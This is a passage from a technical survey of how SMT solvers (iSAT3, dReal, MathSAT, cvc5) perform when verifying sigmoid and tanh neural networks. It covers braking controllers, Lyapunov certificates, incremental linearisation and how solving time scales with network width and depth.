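Memory use is also hard to attribute to a single cause. The plain translation ran out of memory only on the simple property with ten or more steps, where iSAT3 used extended precision and stored about 16.7 million variables within five minutes. On the complex property with ten steps and ordinary precision, it reached only 725,342 variables before the time limit. The higher precision may have led iSAT3 to keep far more new bounds, so the number of steps probably explains only part of the jump in memory use.

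The complex property is a better test of the search, and its solving time does not rise steadily with the number of steps, even with the special routines. Ten steps took 1.74 seconds, less than half the time for five. For one, two and ten steps, the number of variables is exactly 54 plus 138 per step. For three, four and five steps, iSAT3 ended up with 9, 31 and 31 more than that. Since stored bounds count as variables, the surplus suggests that iSAT3 had to search more in these runs, while it solved the ten-step formula almost entirely by propagation. A larger formula can thus be easier to solve if its constraints allow the solver to reach a conflict sooner.

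Scheibler and colleagues concluded that even with the special routines, iSAT3 could handle only fairly small numbers of steps and very basic safety properties. They planned to look for better ways to choose which variable to split, and to explore Lyapunov's stability theory, which can show that a system stays near a safe state without following it step by step.

### Work at Oldenburg from 2021 to 2024

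*Functional verification of cyber-physical systems containing machine-learnt components* (Moradkhani and Fränzle, 2021) proposed iSAT for networks with non-ReLU activation functions, which most SMT solvers and specialised verifiers did not support. Martin Fränzle, one of iSAT's original developers, also co-wrote the study of the braking networks. *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* and the doctoral thesis Moradkhani submitted in 2024 continued this research.

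The abstracts of these three works give no solving times by width or depth. Neither the 2021 article nor the LSTM paper cites dReal, so neither is likely to compare it with iSAT. Grundt and colleagues called a comparison with other tools indispensable but left it for future work. The thesis appears to be the most recent work on neural networks with iSAT, and there seem to be no later measurements from 2025 or 2026.

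### Safety proofs for the braking networks

The second experiment by Grundt and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on width and depth. They tried to prove the braking property, which covers all gaps of up to 400 metres, for each of the sixteen braking networks. This time they used the version of iSAT with balanced sums and only the dedicated and compositional encodings, and again allowed four hours per run.

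With the dedicated encoding, iSAT finished eight of the sixteen runs and proved six networks safe. With the compositional encoding, it finished four and proved two safe. Grundt and colleagues show solving times for individual runs only in plots, so the grid lists outcomes instead of times. "Both" means iSAT found a proof with each encoding.

| Hidden layers | 12 nodes per layer | 25 nodes per layer | 50 nodes per layer | 100 nodes per layer |
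|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | both | no proof | dedicated only | dedicated only |
| 3 | dedicated only | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| 4 | no proof | no proof | dedicated only | no proof |
| 5 | both | no proof | no proof | no proof |

With the dedicated encoding, iSAT timed out on eight of the ten networks without a proof. On the other two, it finished without proving the property, so it must have returned a candidate solution or a counterexample. The paper does not identify these two networks.

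iSAT's success does not fall steadily as networks get deeper or wider. Among the networks with 12 nodes per layer, it verified those with two, three and five layers but not the one with four. Among those with two layers, it verified widths of 12, 50 and 100 but not 25. The verified network with two layers of 100 nodes has 10,500 weights, about 21 times as many as the unverified network with four layers of 12.

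iSAT showed a weak tendency to fail more often on larger networks. It proved four of the eight networks with up to 100 hidden nodes, two of the four with more than 100 and up to 200, and none of the four with 250 or more. In a randomly chosen pair of one proved and one unproved network, the proved one is smaller about 71 percent of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with an expected 50 percent if size made no difference. With only sixteen networks, however, a deviation at least this large in either direction would arise by chance almost one time in five.

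iSAT also proved fewer of the deeper networks, with three of the four proved at two layers but only one of four at each greater depth. The deeper networks also have more nodes in total, so the grid can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

### Why similar networks had different outcomes

The pattern may be irregular because the training data contained no gaps below 400 metres. The networks therefore had to extrapolate over almost the whole region that iSAT checked.

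At more than 20 metres per second, the train needs at least 286 metres to stop, so braking is the correct advice in all nearby training examples with gaps between 400 and 686 metres. A network that also advises braking at smaller gaps satisfies the property. But training did not require a wide margin there, and networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently below 400 metres. Some of the unproved networks may violate the property, in which case no solver could have proved them safe.

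The earlier comparison of encodings provides another check, because it used the same sixteen networks. The only proofs reported there were in scenario D, which also required the network to advise braking, for the networks with two layers of 25 nodes and two layers of 50 nodes. Of these two, only the network with two layers of 50 nodes also has a proof for the braking property. The other five networks with a proof for that property, including the smallest one, with 24 hidden nodes, have no reported proof in scenario D.

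Part of the difference could come from the changes to iSAT between the two experiments. But a faster solver would not explain why iSAT no longer produced a proof for the network with 25 nodes per layer. The two properties cover different regions, and a network can have a wide margin in one and a narrow margin, or none, in the other. A ranking of networks by difficulty therefore holds only for the property tested.

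### What one network per size can show

A proof for a network with 200 hidden nodes shows that iSAT can handle at least some networks of that size. A timeout gives much less information, because training usually starts from random weights. Retraining the network would produce different weights and a different margin, and iSAT might then succeed.

Suppose iSAT could prove the property within four hours for half of all networks of every size. A grid with one network per size would then contain about eight successes in random places, and it would probably look no more regular than the one above. Measuring the success rate at each size with a standard error of at most ten percentage points would require 25 networks per size, or 400 in total. With a four-hour limit, this could take up to 1,600 hours of computing for each encoding, or about 67 days on a machine that runs one query at a time.

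The comparison between the encodings is more reliable because both ran on the same networks. The dedicated encoding proved both networks that the compositional one proved, and four more on which the compositional one timed out. Differences in margin can't explain the difference in results, since both encodings describe the same function.

### Digit recognition

The two networks for handwritten digits are much larger. One has hidden layers of 392 and 196 nodes (588 in total), and the other has hidden layers of 784 and 392 nodes (1,176 in total). The robustness test ran one query per wrong digit for each of 20 images, which gave 180 queries per network and 360 in all. Each query had a four-hour limit.

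| Encoding | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 119 (33.1%) | 241 (66.9%) |
| Compositional | 118 (32.8%) | 242 (67.2%) |

In both rows, the proofs and timeouts add up to 360, so iSAT returned neither a counterexample nor a candidate solution for any query. With the dedicated encoding, the timeouts alone took 964 hours, or about 40 days of computing.

Grundt and colleagues write that iSAT proved 119 "networks" safe, but these are queries, not networks. Each image needs nine proofs, so the 119 could cover at most 13 of the 40 pairs of image and network, and might not include all nine for any pair. Some wrong digits are probably much easier to exclude than others. A clearly written 1 may look much less like an 8 than like a 7, so the margin differs between queries even around the same image.

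Proofs and timeouts were split almost evenly between the two networks, so each had about 60 proofs. The larger network has twice as many hidden nodes as the smaller one and, based on its layer sizes, about 926,000 weights, which is 2.4 times as many. This difference had no visible effect on the share of proofs.

The four-hour time limit may have hidden a difference in solving time between the two networks. With 784 inputs, iSAT probably succeeds only on queries that it can settle with few splits. If such a query takes ten minutes on the smaller network and 2.4 times as long on the larger one, both runs finish well within the limit and count as proofs, so the success rates do not differ even though the solving times do. There is again only one network of each size, so the larger one may also have happened to have wider margins.

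The two encodings performed almost equally here, perhaps because sigmoids make up a small part of the formula. In the smaller digit network, the weighted sums take about 772,000 primitive constraints. Replacing the compositional encoding with the dedicated one removes three constraints per hidden node, or 1,764 in total. This is a reduction of about 0.2 percent, compared with 14 percent in the smallest braking network.

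## Measured times with dReal

Most published dReal times on smooth networks come from control engineering, where the network is one part of a physical system. The solver must show, for example, that a car stays near its path or that a pendulum returns to rest. Most of these networks use tanh instead of the sigmoid.

### What barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions ask of the solver

A barrier certificate proves that a system never gets from a set of starting states to a set of unsafe states. It is a function B of the system's state that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, which the third condition rules out. The solver searches for a violation of each condition. A network that controls the system appears in the third condition because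 its output affects how the state, and therefore B, changes.

A Lyapunov function V behaves like the energy of a system that comes to rest. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the system is certain to return to rest. V can itself be a network, in which case its rate of change depends on the network's derivatives. A query about V then combines the network, its derivatives and the equations of motion, whereas the braking query contains only the network and limits on its inputs and outputs. However, control queries often have only two inputs, such as an angle and its rate of change.

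Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, give a small example with a single node, V = tanh(a1·x1 + a2·x2 + b), in a system where x1 changes at the rate −x2² and x2 at the rate sin(x1). The solver looks for a state with x1² + x2² ≥ ε that satisfies

V ≤ 0, or a1(1 − V²)(−x2²) + a2(1 − V²) sin(x1) ≥ 0.

The factor 1 − V² is the derivative of tanh. In a larger network, every hidden node contributes such a factor, and the factors of successive layers multiply.

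The condition with ε excludes a small ball around the resting point from the search. Without it, the query would always be borderline, because V stops changing at the resting point and hardly changes near it. Suppose V = x² and x changes at the rate −x, so that V changes at the rate −2x². The solver then looks for an x with x² ≥ ε and −2x² ≥ 0. No such x exists. With a delta of 0.01 and ε = 0.04, the weakened query requires x² ≥ 0.03 and x² ≤ 0.005, so dReal must return unsat. With ε = 0.01, it requires only x² ≥ 0 and x² ≤ 0.005, so dReal may return delta-sat even though the original query has no solution. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend a delta far smaller than ε.

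### Why tanh times are evidence on sigmoids

Since tanh(z) = 2 sig(2z) − 1, rescaling the weights and biases turns any tanh network into a sigmoid network with the same number of nodes. The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same margin, and interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for both, apart from rounding. However, training can lead to different weights for the two activation functions, so the solving time for a tanh network is only a guide to the time for a sigmoid network of the same size.

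The usual formula for the sigmoid's derivative, s(1 − s), contains the output s twice, so interval arithmetic can overestimate its range. If s lies in [0.25, 0.75], interval arithmetic gives [0.0625, 0.5625], but the true range is [0.1875, 0.25]. Writing the derivative as (1 − tanh²(z/2))/4 gives the true range because the input z occurs only once. A Lyapunov query on a sigmoid network could therefore take much longer than the same query on the equivalent tanh network if the user writes the derivative as s(1 − s).

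### A car steered by up to 1,000 nodes

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest measurements of how dReal's solving time changes with width. The system is a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The network receives the car's distance from the path and its heading error, and outputs the turning rate. It has one hidden layer, and all its nodes use tanh. The car starts within a distance of 1 from the path and within about 11 degrees of the right direction. It must never get further than 5 from the path or turn almost 90 degrees away from it.

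To find a barrier certificate, the team simulated the car and used linear programming to fit a quadratic function that decreased along the simulated paths. dReal then checked whether the function decreased everywhere outside the starting set. If dReal returned a counterexample, the team simulated the car from that state, fitted a new function and tried again. Each row of the table averages 30 experiments with different initial simulations. The last column includes the simulations, the fitting and two final checks that don't involve the network.

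| Hidden nodes | Queries per experiment | Seconds per query | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 49 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 122 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 43 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

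Up to 100 nodes, the time per query shows no clear trend. From 100 to 1,000 nodes, it grows about twelvefold, while the number of weights grows tenfold. The networks with 300 and 500 nodes are too slow to support the conclusion that dReal examined roughly the same number of boxes at every width and only spent longer on each. At 90, 700 and 1,000 nodes, the first function almost always passed, so nearly all of those queries ended in proofs.

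Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to dReal's heuristics, which usually work well but can occasionally lead to a long search. The averages don't show how often this happened. An average of 380 seconds could mean that most queries were slow, or that one query took several hours and the rest were quick. The 30 experiments at each width also appear to use the same trained network, so each average covers different candidate functions but only one set of weights. As with the braking networks, another network with 300 nodes might have been much easier to verify.

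The paper does not give the delta. This has no bearing on the proofs, but a smaller delta could have made the searches longer.

### Lyapunov functions with tanh networks

Chang and colleagues, one of whom co-developed dReal, trained a controller and a Lyapunov network together, using dReal's counterexamples as new training data. With delta set to 0.01, dReal's checks took 0.6 seconds for an inverted pendulum and 0.2 seconds for a vehicle that follows a circular path, both with two state variables. The checks took 50.84 seconds for a ducted fan with six state variables and 458.27 seconds for a two-link robot with four. The table gives no unit for these times, but seconds seem likely. The times may include searches that ended with a counterexample as well as the final proof.

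The two longer times, for the fan and the robot, are for proofs of slightly relaxed conditions instead of the original ones. The team relaxed the conditions at the end of training so that dReal would not run into numerical problems. One possible cause of these problems is the size of ε, which was 0.01 in the final checks on both systems. If delta was also still 0.01, dReal could return delta-sat for conditions that held, as in the example with V = x².

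The vehicle's proof has a different flaw. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that the published code forces the steering to zero at the supposed resting point, where the vehicle has to steer to stay on the circle. The vehicle therefore cannot rest there, and because the query describes the wrong system, the proof doesn't establish stability even if dReal answered the query correctly.

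Chang and colleagues used two-layer networks but do not give their widths in the main text. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) also uses dReal with a delta of 0.01, and its Lyapunov networks have only six hidden nodes.

More detailed figures are available for LyZNet, a Python tool that trains Lyapunov networks and verifies them with dReal. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, and *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports further examples. The experiments in both papers ran on a 2020 laptop with four processor cores. The Van der Pol equation in the table describes an oscillator, and μ controls how nonlinear it is.

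| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 2 | 2 layers of 30 nodes | 973 seconds |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 2 | 2 layers of 30 nodes | 442 seconds |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | 2 layers of 30 nodes | 3,375 seconds |
| Ten-variable system | 10 | 1 small layer | 356 seconds |
| Ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 20 | 3 layers of 10 nodes per oscillator | 46,611 seconds |

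The networks in the first three rows have the same size and number of inputs, yet the slowest verification takes almost eight times as long as the fastest. Each verification time also covers more than one query, because LyZNet uses bisection to search for the largest region of attraction it can prove. It tries a region, then a larger one if the proof succeeds or a smaller one if it fails. The search ends close to the point where the property stops being provable, so some of the queries have very small margins. A single query for a fixed, smaller region could be much faster.

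Verifying the system in the last row took almost 13 hours, although each oscillator had its own network with only 30 hidden nodes. The team verified the oscillators separately and then combined the results, because twenty variables were too many to treat at once. For the ten-variable system, they kept the network small for the same reason.

No series in these works varies depth at a fixed width. The closest evidence is a recommendation in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, which chose its network sizes so that dReal could verify them. It found that two hidden layers of up to 30 nodes, or three of up to 10, offered a good balance between what the network can represent and what dReal can verify. With two inputs and one output, the two-layer network has up to 990 weights and the three-layer network has up to 230, less than a quarter as many. The recommendation is a rule of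 thumb and not a measured limit, but it fits the expectation that bounds on the output, and on the derivatives, get looser with every layer.

### Comparisons with a newer verifier

Li and colleagues also compared dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds each layer above and below by linear functions. They belong to the group that developed α,β-CROWN and had extended it for this purpose, so they were comparing dReal with their own tool. The controller and the Lyapunov function in their systems are both neural networks. The Lyapunov network ends in a sigmoid, and the controller uses tanh to limit its output. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

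| System | State variables | dReal: seconds | α,β-CROWN: seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 39,265.21 | 3.94 | 10,000 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359.27 | 3.00 | 120 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,479.55 | 3.64 | 410 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709.19 | 3.94 | 430 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 113.72 | 3.77 | 30 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 142.20 | 3.67 | 39 |
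| Cart and pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 | – |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | no time given | 209,504 | – |

Li and colleagues put the advantage at 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest ratio in their table is 30. Even a ratio of 30 is too large to dismiss as noise, but the ratios don't measure the search methods alone. Their paper gives neither the hardware nor dReal's delta. α,β-CROWN usually runs on a graphics processor, while dReal runs on ordinary processor cores. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025), for example, dReal ran on server processors and α,β-CROWN on an H100, a fast Nvidia graphics processor.

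The extended verifier also avoids bisection. If it finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, it shrinks the region slightly and continues, keeping what it has already proved. Li and colleagues do not say whether dReal's times include a bisection. If they do, part of the extended verifier's speed advantage comes from shrinking the region this way, and one could try something similar with dReal.

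α,β-CROWN took between 3 and 4 seconds on each of the six systems with two state variables, which suggests that much of this was fixed startup time. dReal's slowest time was about 345 times its fastest. The size of the region does not explain this difference. The example region listed for the pendulum with large torque is about 70 times as large as the one for the Van der Pol system, yet dReal finished the pendulum 27 times faster.

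The Van der Pol result also shows that times from different papers are hard to compare. LyZNet took 973 seconds on a Van der Pol system, about a fortieth of dReal's time in the table above. But LyZNet's system had no controller, ran backward in time and used a different Lyapunov network, so the gap is not evidence that dReal had become slower or that one team had used it badly.

*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, a later extension of LyZNet, still uses dReal for a quadratic Lyapunov function but uses α,β-CROWN for the neural one. dReal is also still used for small systems with neural controllers. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), it certified a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) names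 limited scalability as the weakness of SMT solvers, but it also proposes its own verification method.

### Did few inputs make the wide networks feasible?

If a solver splits only the inputs, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the solver can cover two dimensions finely with little computation. The hidden nodes don't add dimensions if the user writes the whole network as one expression in the inputs, as Chang and colleagues do in their example.

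LyZNet's tests on the ten-variable system show that the number and range of the inputs can greatly affect solving time even without a network. The developers checked a quadratic Lyapunov function on three regions of increasing size, treating all ten variables together. dReal needed 0.19 seconds with every variable between −1 and 1, and 4.3 seconds with every variable between −4 and 4. With a range from −10 to 10, it had not finished after 12 hours. When the developers divided the system into five parts with two variables each, the check on the largest region took about two seconds.

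The newer verifier also takes much longer on systems with more state variables. Li and colleagues needed less than 4 seconds for each system with two state variables but more than 21 hours for the cart and pole, which has four. For the quadrotor, which has six, they needed 58 hours and proved only that the system cannot leave one particular region. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which presents a competing method for ReLU networks, also describes branch and bound with α,β-CROWN as often requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for complex, higher-dimensional systems. Systems with more state variables also have more complicated equations of motion, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

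Verification can be slow even with few inputs. LyZNet's networks had two inputs and only 60 hidden nodes, but verifying them took between 7 and 56 minutes. Chang and colleagues needed nine times as long for the robot with four state variables as for the fan with six. dReal took almost 11 hours on Li and colleagues' Van der Pol system, which has only two state variables.

The car's networks had two further advantages. dReal didn't have to differentiate them, because the barrier function was quadratic and the network only supplied the steering. They also had a single hidden layer, so each additional node added three weights, two from the inputs and one to the output. The network with 1,000 hidden nodes therefore had 3,000 weights, about as many as the braking network with two layers of 50. A second hidden layer of 1,000 nodes would have added a million weights.

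Tuncali and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with more inputs or a second layer, so their times cannot separate the effect of having few inputs from the effect of having one layer. Probably the two inputs kept the number of boxes manageable and the single layer kept the work in each box small. Their result at a width of 1,000 therefore does not show that dReal could handle a network with several layers of that width, or one with a single wide layer and hundreds of inputs.

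## Other SMT solvers on the same kind of network: MathSAT and cvc5

MathSAT and cvc5 are general-purpose SMT solvers that accept the exponential function but do not search by splitting boxes. They replace each exponential with an unknown function, solve the simpler problem, and add straight-line bounds wherever a proposed solution contradicts the actual exponential function. This method, called incremental linearisation, preserves the relations between weighted sums that interval arithmetic loses. Even so, in a 2023 test on small sigmoid networks, MathSAT solved only 7 of 30 queries within an hour, and cvc5 solved none.

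### The refinement loop

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, developed the method for exp and sin and built it on top of MathSAT. At first, the solver knows only a few facts about exp. Its value is always positive, equals 1 at zero, and is below 1 for negative inputs and above 1 for positive ones. Also, exp(a) > a + 1 for every a except zero. The solver then works in a loop:

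1. Solve the linear problem. If it has no solution, return unsat.
2. Otherwise, compare the proposed value of each exponential with upper and lower bounds on the true value, calculated from Taylor series.
3. If a proposed value lies outside its bounds, add a line that excludes it and go back to step 1.
4. If all values lie within their bounds, try to prove that a real solution exists. If that fails, tighten the bounds and go back to step 2.

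An unsat answer also holds for the original query, because every added line is true of exp and so excludes no real solution.

The graph of exp curves upward, so a tangent lies below it everywhere. A secant, which connects two points of the graph, lies above it between those points. If a proposed value of exp is too low, the solver adds a tangent as a lower bound. If the value is too high, it adds two secants as upper bounds, one on each side of the proposed input. Each secant bound holds only between its endpoints, so the solver adds it as an implication.

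The sigmoid constraint h · (1 + exp(−z)) = 1 also contains a product of two variables. MathSAT replaces products with an unknown function too and bounds them with tangent planes, as Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) explain in *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions*. cvc5 does something similar. *Solving nonlinear real arithmetic in cvc5* (Kremer, 2022) gives an example with the constraints x > 2, y > −1 and x · y < 2. The solver first assigns x = 3, y = 0 and x · y = 1, so it adds the rule that the product is 0 whenever y is 0. It then assigns x = 3, y = 1 and x · y = 0, which requires another rule.

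For polynomials, cvc5 can also fall back on an exact method. In *Cooperating Techniques for Solving Nonlinear Real Arithmetic in the cvc5 SMT Solver*, Kremer, Reynolds and colleagues (2022) combine incremental linearisation with such a method to get a procedure that is complete for polynomials but not for exponentials.

### Two refinements for one sigmoid

Take a single sigmoid with z in [−1, 1] and the property 0.25 < h < 0.75. The property is true, because h really lies between 0.268 and 0.732. Write a = −z and e = exp(a). To keep the example short, we handle the product by hand: h ≥ 0.75 means e ≤ 1/3, and h ≤ 0.25 means e ≥ 3. The query is then

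a in [−1, 1], and (e ≤ 1/3 or e ≥ 3).

Suppose the solver first proposes a = −1 and e = 0.2, which satisfies all the initial facts. The Taylor polynomials of degree 5 and 6 show that exp(−1) lies between 0.366 and 0.369, so the proposed value is too low. The solver adds the tangent to the lower polynomial at a = −1:

e ≥ 11/30 + (3/8)(a + 1).

The right side is at least 11/30 for every a in the range. Since 11/30 is greater than 1/3, one line rules out e ≤ 1/3 for all allowed inputs.

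Only e ≥ 3 is left. Suppose the next proposal is a = 1 and e = 3.5. The true value lies between 2.716 and 2.721, so this proposal is too high. The solver needs a second point on each side of a = 1 to draw its secants, and we assume it picks −1 and 2. Between −1 and 1, the secant gives

e ≤ 0.369 + 1.176(a + 1).

This caps e at 2.721, so e ≥ 3 is impossible too. The linear problem has no solution, and the solver returns unsat.

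The number of rounds depends on which values the solver proposes. If it had proposed a = 0.5 and e = 3 in the second round, the secant from 0.5 to 2 would still have allowed e to reach about 3.56 at a = 1, and the proof would have needed at least one more round. In a real network, h also feeds into the next layer, so the solver has to refine the product as well as the exponential for every node.

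### Lines compared with boxes

For this one sigmoid, iSAT would be faster because a single forward pass gives the exact range of h. Lines become useful when several nodes depend on the same input. In the two-neuron network with weighted sums 4x − 2 and 2 − 4x, a linear solver always enforces that the two sums add up to zero. Incremental linearisation loses precision only in the gaps between the lines and the curves.

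These gaps also shrink faster than boxes do as the input interval narrows. Cimatti and colleagues point out that interval propagation in effect approximates a curve by constant pieces, while their method uses sloping ones. For inputs in [0, 0.5], a box around the graph of exp is 0.649 high, while the secant is at most 0.041 above the graph. Halving the interval to [0, 0.25] reduces the box's height to 0.284 and the largest gap to 0.009.

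The extra precision gives the solver more work, because every line makes the linear problem larger and every secant adds a case for the Boolean search. MathSAT also calculates with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become long enough to slow the solver down. Cimatti and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with simpler fractions and using longer ones only if necessary.

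They also compared MathSAT with iSAT3 and dReal, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table gives the number of unsat answers on versions of the problems with variables limited to [−300, 300], as iSAT3 required.

| Problems | MathSAT | iSAT3 | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 887 from bounded model checking | 556 | 470 | 403 |
| 681 mathematical inequalities | 215 | 212 | 302 |

MathSAT did best on the model-checking problems, some of which have tens of real variables, and dReal did best on the inequalities. All 681 inequality problems are unsatisfiable, but iSAT3 gave an inconclusive answer on 137 of them and dReal on 245. MathSAT's advantage on the model-checking problems may extend to neural networks, which also have many variables, but the comparison did not include any networks.

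### The motor-temperature networks

In *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) tested unmodified SMT solvers on networks trained with 185 hours of sensor data from an electric motor. They wanted to update Pulina and Tacchella's 2012 comparison. Each network uses nine measurements to predict the motor's torque and the temperatures of two parts of its stator. They trained five architectures, each with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. In their notation, [32] is one hidden layer of 32 nodes, and [16-8] is a layer of 16 followed by one of 8.

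The solvers check local robustness, which means that if each input changes by at most the input tolerance (0.001, 0.01 or 0.1), every output must change by less than the output tolerance (0.1 or 1). There are 30 queries per activation function. Each solver ran with its default settings and a one-hour limit on a 3.6-gigahertz workstation.

On the ReLU networks, MathSAT and cvc5 each solved 29 queries, while Z3 and Yices2, which did not support exponentials, each solved 26. On the sigmoid networks, MathSAT solved seven and cvc5 none. Neither solved any of the 30 tanh queries.

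All seven successes on sigmoid networks were unsat answers at an output tolerance of 1. The table shows MathSAT's times in seconds for that tolerance, with a dash for a timeout. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Network | Weights | Sigmoid, input tolerance 0.001 | Sigmoid, 0.01 | Sigmoid, 0.1 | ReLU, input tolerance 0.001 | ReLU, 0.01 | ReLU, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
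| [16] | 192 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| [16-8] | 296 | 209 | 54 | 796 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| [32] | 384 | 1,475 | – | – | 0.05 | 0.5 | 183 |
| [64] | 768 | – | – | – | 0.07 | 8.4 | 2,891 |
| [32-16] | 848 | – | – | – | 0.2 | 20 | – |

At the smallest input tolerance, the query was about 67 times slower with sigmoid than with ReLU for [16], and about 33,000 times slower for [32]. The slowdown from the exponential therefore rose steeply with network size.

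If all the queries for a network use the same reference input, the seven proofs also overlap. A proof for an input tolerance of 0.1 covers the two smaller tolerances, so the results amount to one proof each for [16], [16-8] and [32]. For [16-8], MathSAT proved the property for a tolerance of 0.01 in a quarter of the time it needed for 0.001, although the result for 0.01 implies the result for 0.001.

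### Nodes, layers or weights

Guidotti and colleagues could not tell whether the number of nodes or the number of layers matters more. At an input tolerance of 0.1, MathSAT and cvc5 each verified the ReLU network [64] in about 48 minutes, but all four solvers timed out on [32-16], which has fewer nodes and more layers. By contrast, MathSAT took about 36 times as long on the single-layer network [32] as on [16-8].

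In each pair, the slower network has more weights. Across all five networks, MathSAT's ReLU times at input tolerances of 0.01 and 0.1 increase with the number of weights, and so do its sigmoid times at 0.001, if a timeout counts as the longest time. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, especially with only one trained network per architecture.

The effect of depth is also unclear from the sigmoid times. At an input tolerance of 0.001, going from 16 to 32 nodes in a single layer multiplied the time by 627. If each added node contributed the same factor, eight more nodes would multiply it by 25. Adding a second layer of eight nodes to [16] multiplied it by 89 at this tolerance, which suggests that nodes in a second layer increase solving time more than extra nodes in the first. At 0.01, however, the second layer multiplied the time by only 28.

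### How demanding the queries were

Guidotti and colleagues scaled the data to the range 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, depending on the activation function. For the sigmoid networks, the range was presumably 0 to 1, so an output tolerance of 1 equals the full range of the training data. A proof at this tolerance gives almost no information about whether the predictions are reliable.

Interval arithmetic could probably prove some of these properties in one pass. Suppose every weight in [32] has magnitude w. If each of the nine inputs changes by at most 0.001, each weighted sum changes by at most 0.009w and each sigmoid by at most a quarter of that. The output then changes by at most 32w · 0.009w/4 = 0.072w². This is below 1 unless w exceeds about 3.7, which would be unusually large for a network trained for only five epochs. The property itself may therefore be easy, and the almost 25 minutes MathSAT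 needed for this query probably reflect the work of refining 32 exponentials and products. Guidotti and colleagues did not test iSAT or dReal, so there is no direct comparison on these networks.

At an output tolerance of 0.1, the solvers found counterexamples for all 15 ReLU queries, but MathSAT solved none of the 15 sigmoid queries. If those had counterexamples too, MathSAT may have been unable to confirm them. According to Cimatti and colleagues, MathSAT accepts a proposed solution only if the formula holds for every value the exponentials could take within their bounds. With h and z fixed, an equation such as h · (1 + exp(−z)) = 1 holds for only one value of the exponential, so the check fails unless the solver can eliminate h. A tool that ran the network on the proposed inputs, as NeVer did, might have found counterexamples quickly.

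The ReLU counterexamples are also surprising. At an input tolerance of 0.001, a counterexample requires the output to change by 100 times as much as any single input, yet all five networks had one. Guidotti and colleagues describe the reference output both as the one corresponding to the reference input and as "the correct one". If they used the measured value instead of the network's own output, a counterexample could reflect only an ordinary prediction error.

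The failure on tanh may partly come from the encoding. The team wrote tanh(x) as (exp(x) − exp(−x))/(exp(x) + exp(−x)), which contains two different exponentials. The solver starts without the constraint that their product is 1 and has to approximate each one separately. Writing tanh(x) as 2 sig(2x) − 1 would need only one exponential per node. The tanh queries may also have been harder regardless of the encoding, because an output tolerance of 1 is only half the range if the data run from −1 to 1.

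### Vision tasks and newer solvers

The same team published two evaluations on computer vision in 2023. *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers* is a self-described short status report on whether nonlinear solvers can efficiently handle networks with functions such as the sigmoid. *Verifying Neural Networks with SMT* is a two-page paper from a European project on dependable networks for safety-critical uses. Neither abstract gives network sizes or solving times, so they add no evidence on how width and depth affect solving time.

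Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) tested newer versions of the solvers, though not on neural networks. In *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, they ran MathSAT 5.6.15, cvc5 1.3.2 and dReal 4.21 on 2,512 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and compared them with their own extension of Yices2, which bounds exp and sin with higher-degree curves instead of lines. With a fixed tolerance, the extension returned 954 unsat answers. It was far ahead of MathSAT in the first ten seconds, but by the time limit its lead had shrunk to 44 problems. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues infer that lines may take longer to become precise but scale better. cvc5 found more solutions than MathSAT but fewer proofs, which fits its poor result on the sigmoid networks, where every solved query needed a proof.

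In the same comparison, dReal returned delta-sat on 558 problems at a tolerance of 0.001, but the Yices2 extension proved that at least 226 of them have no solution. Reducing dReal's tolerance to a billionth made little difference to its overall results.

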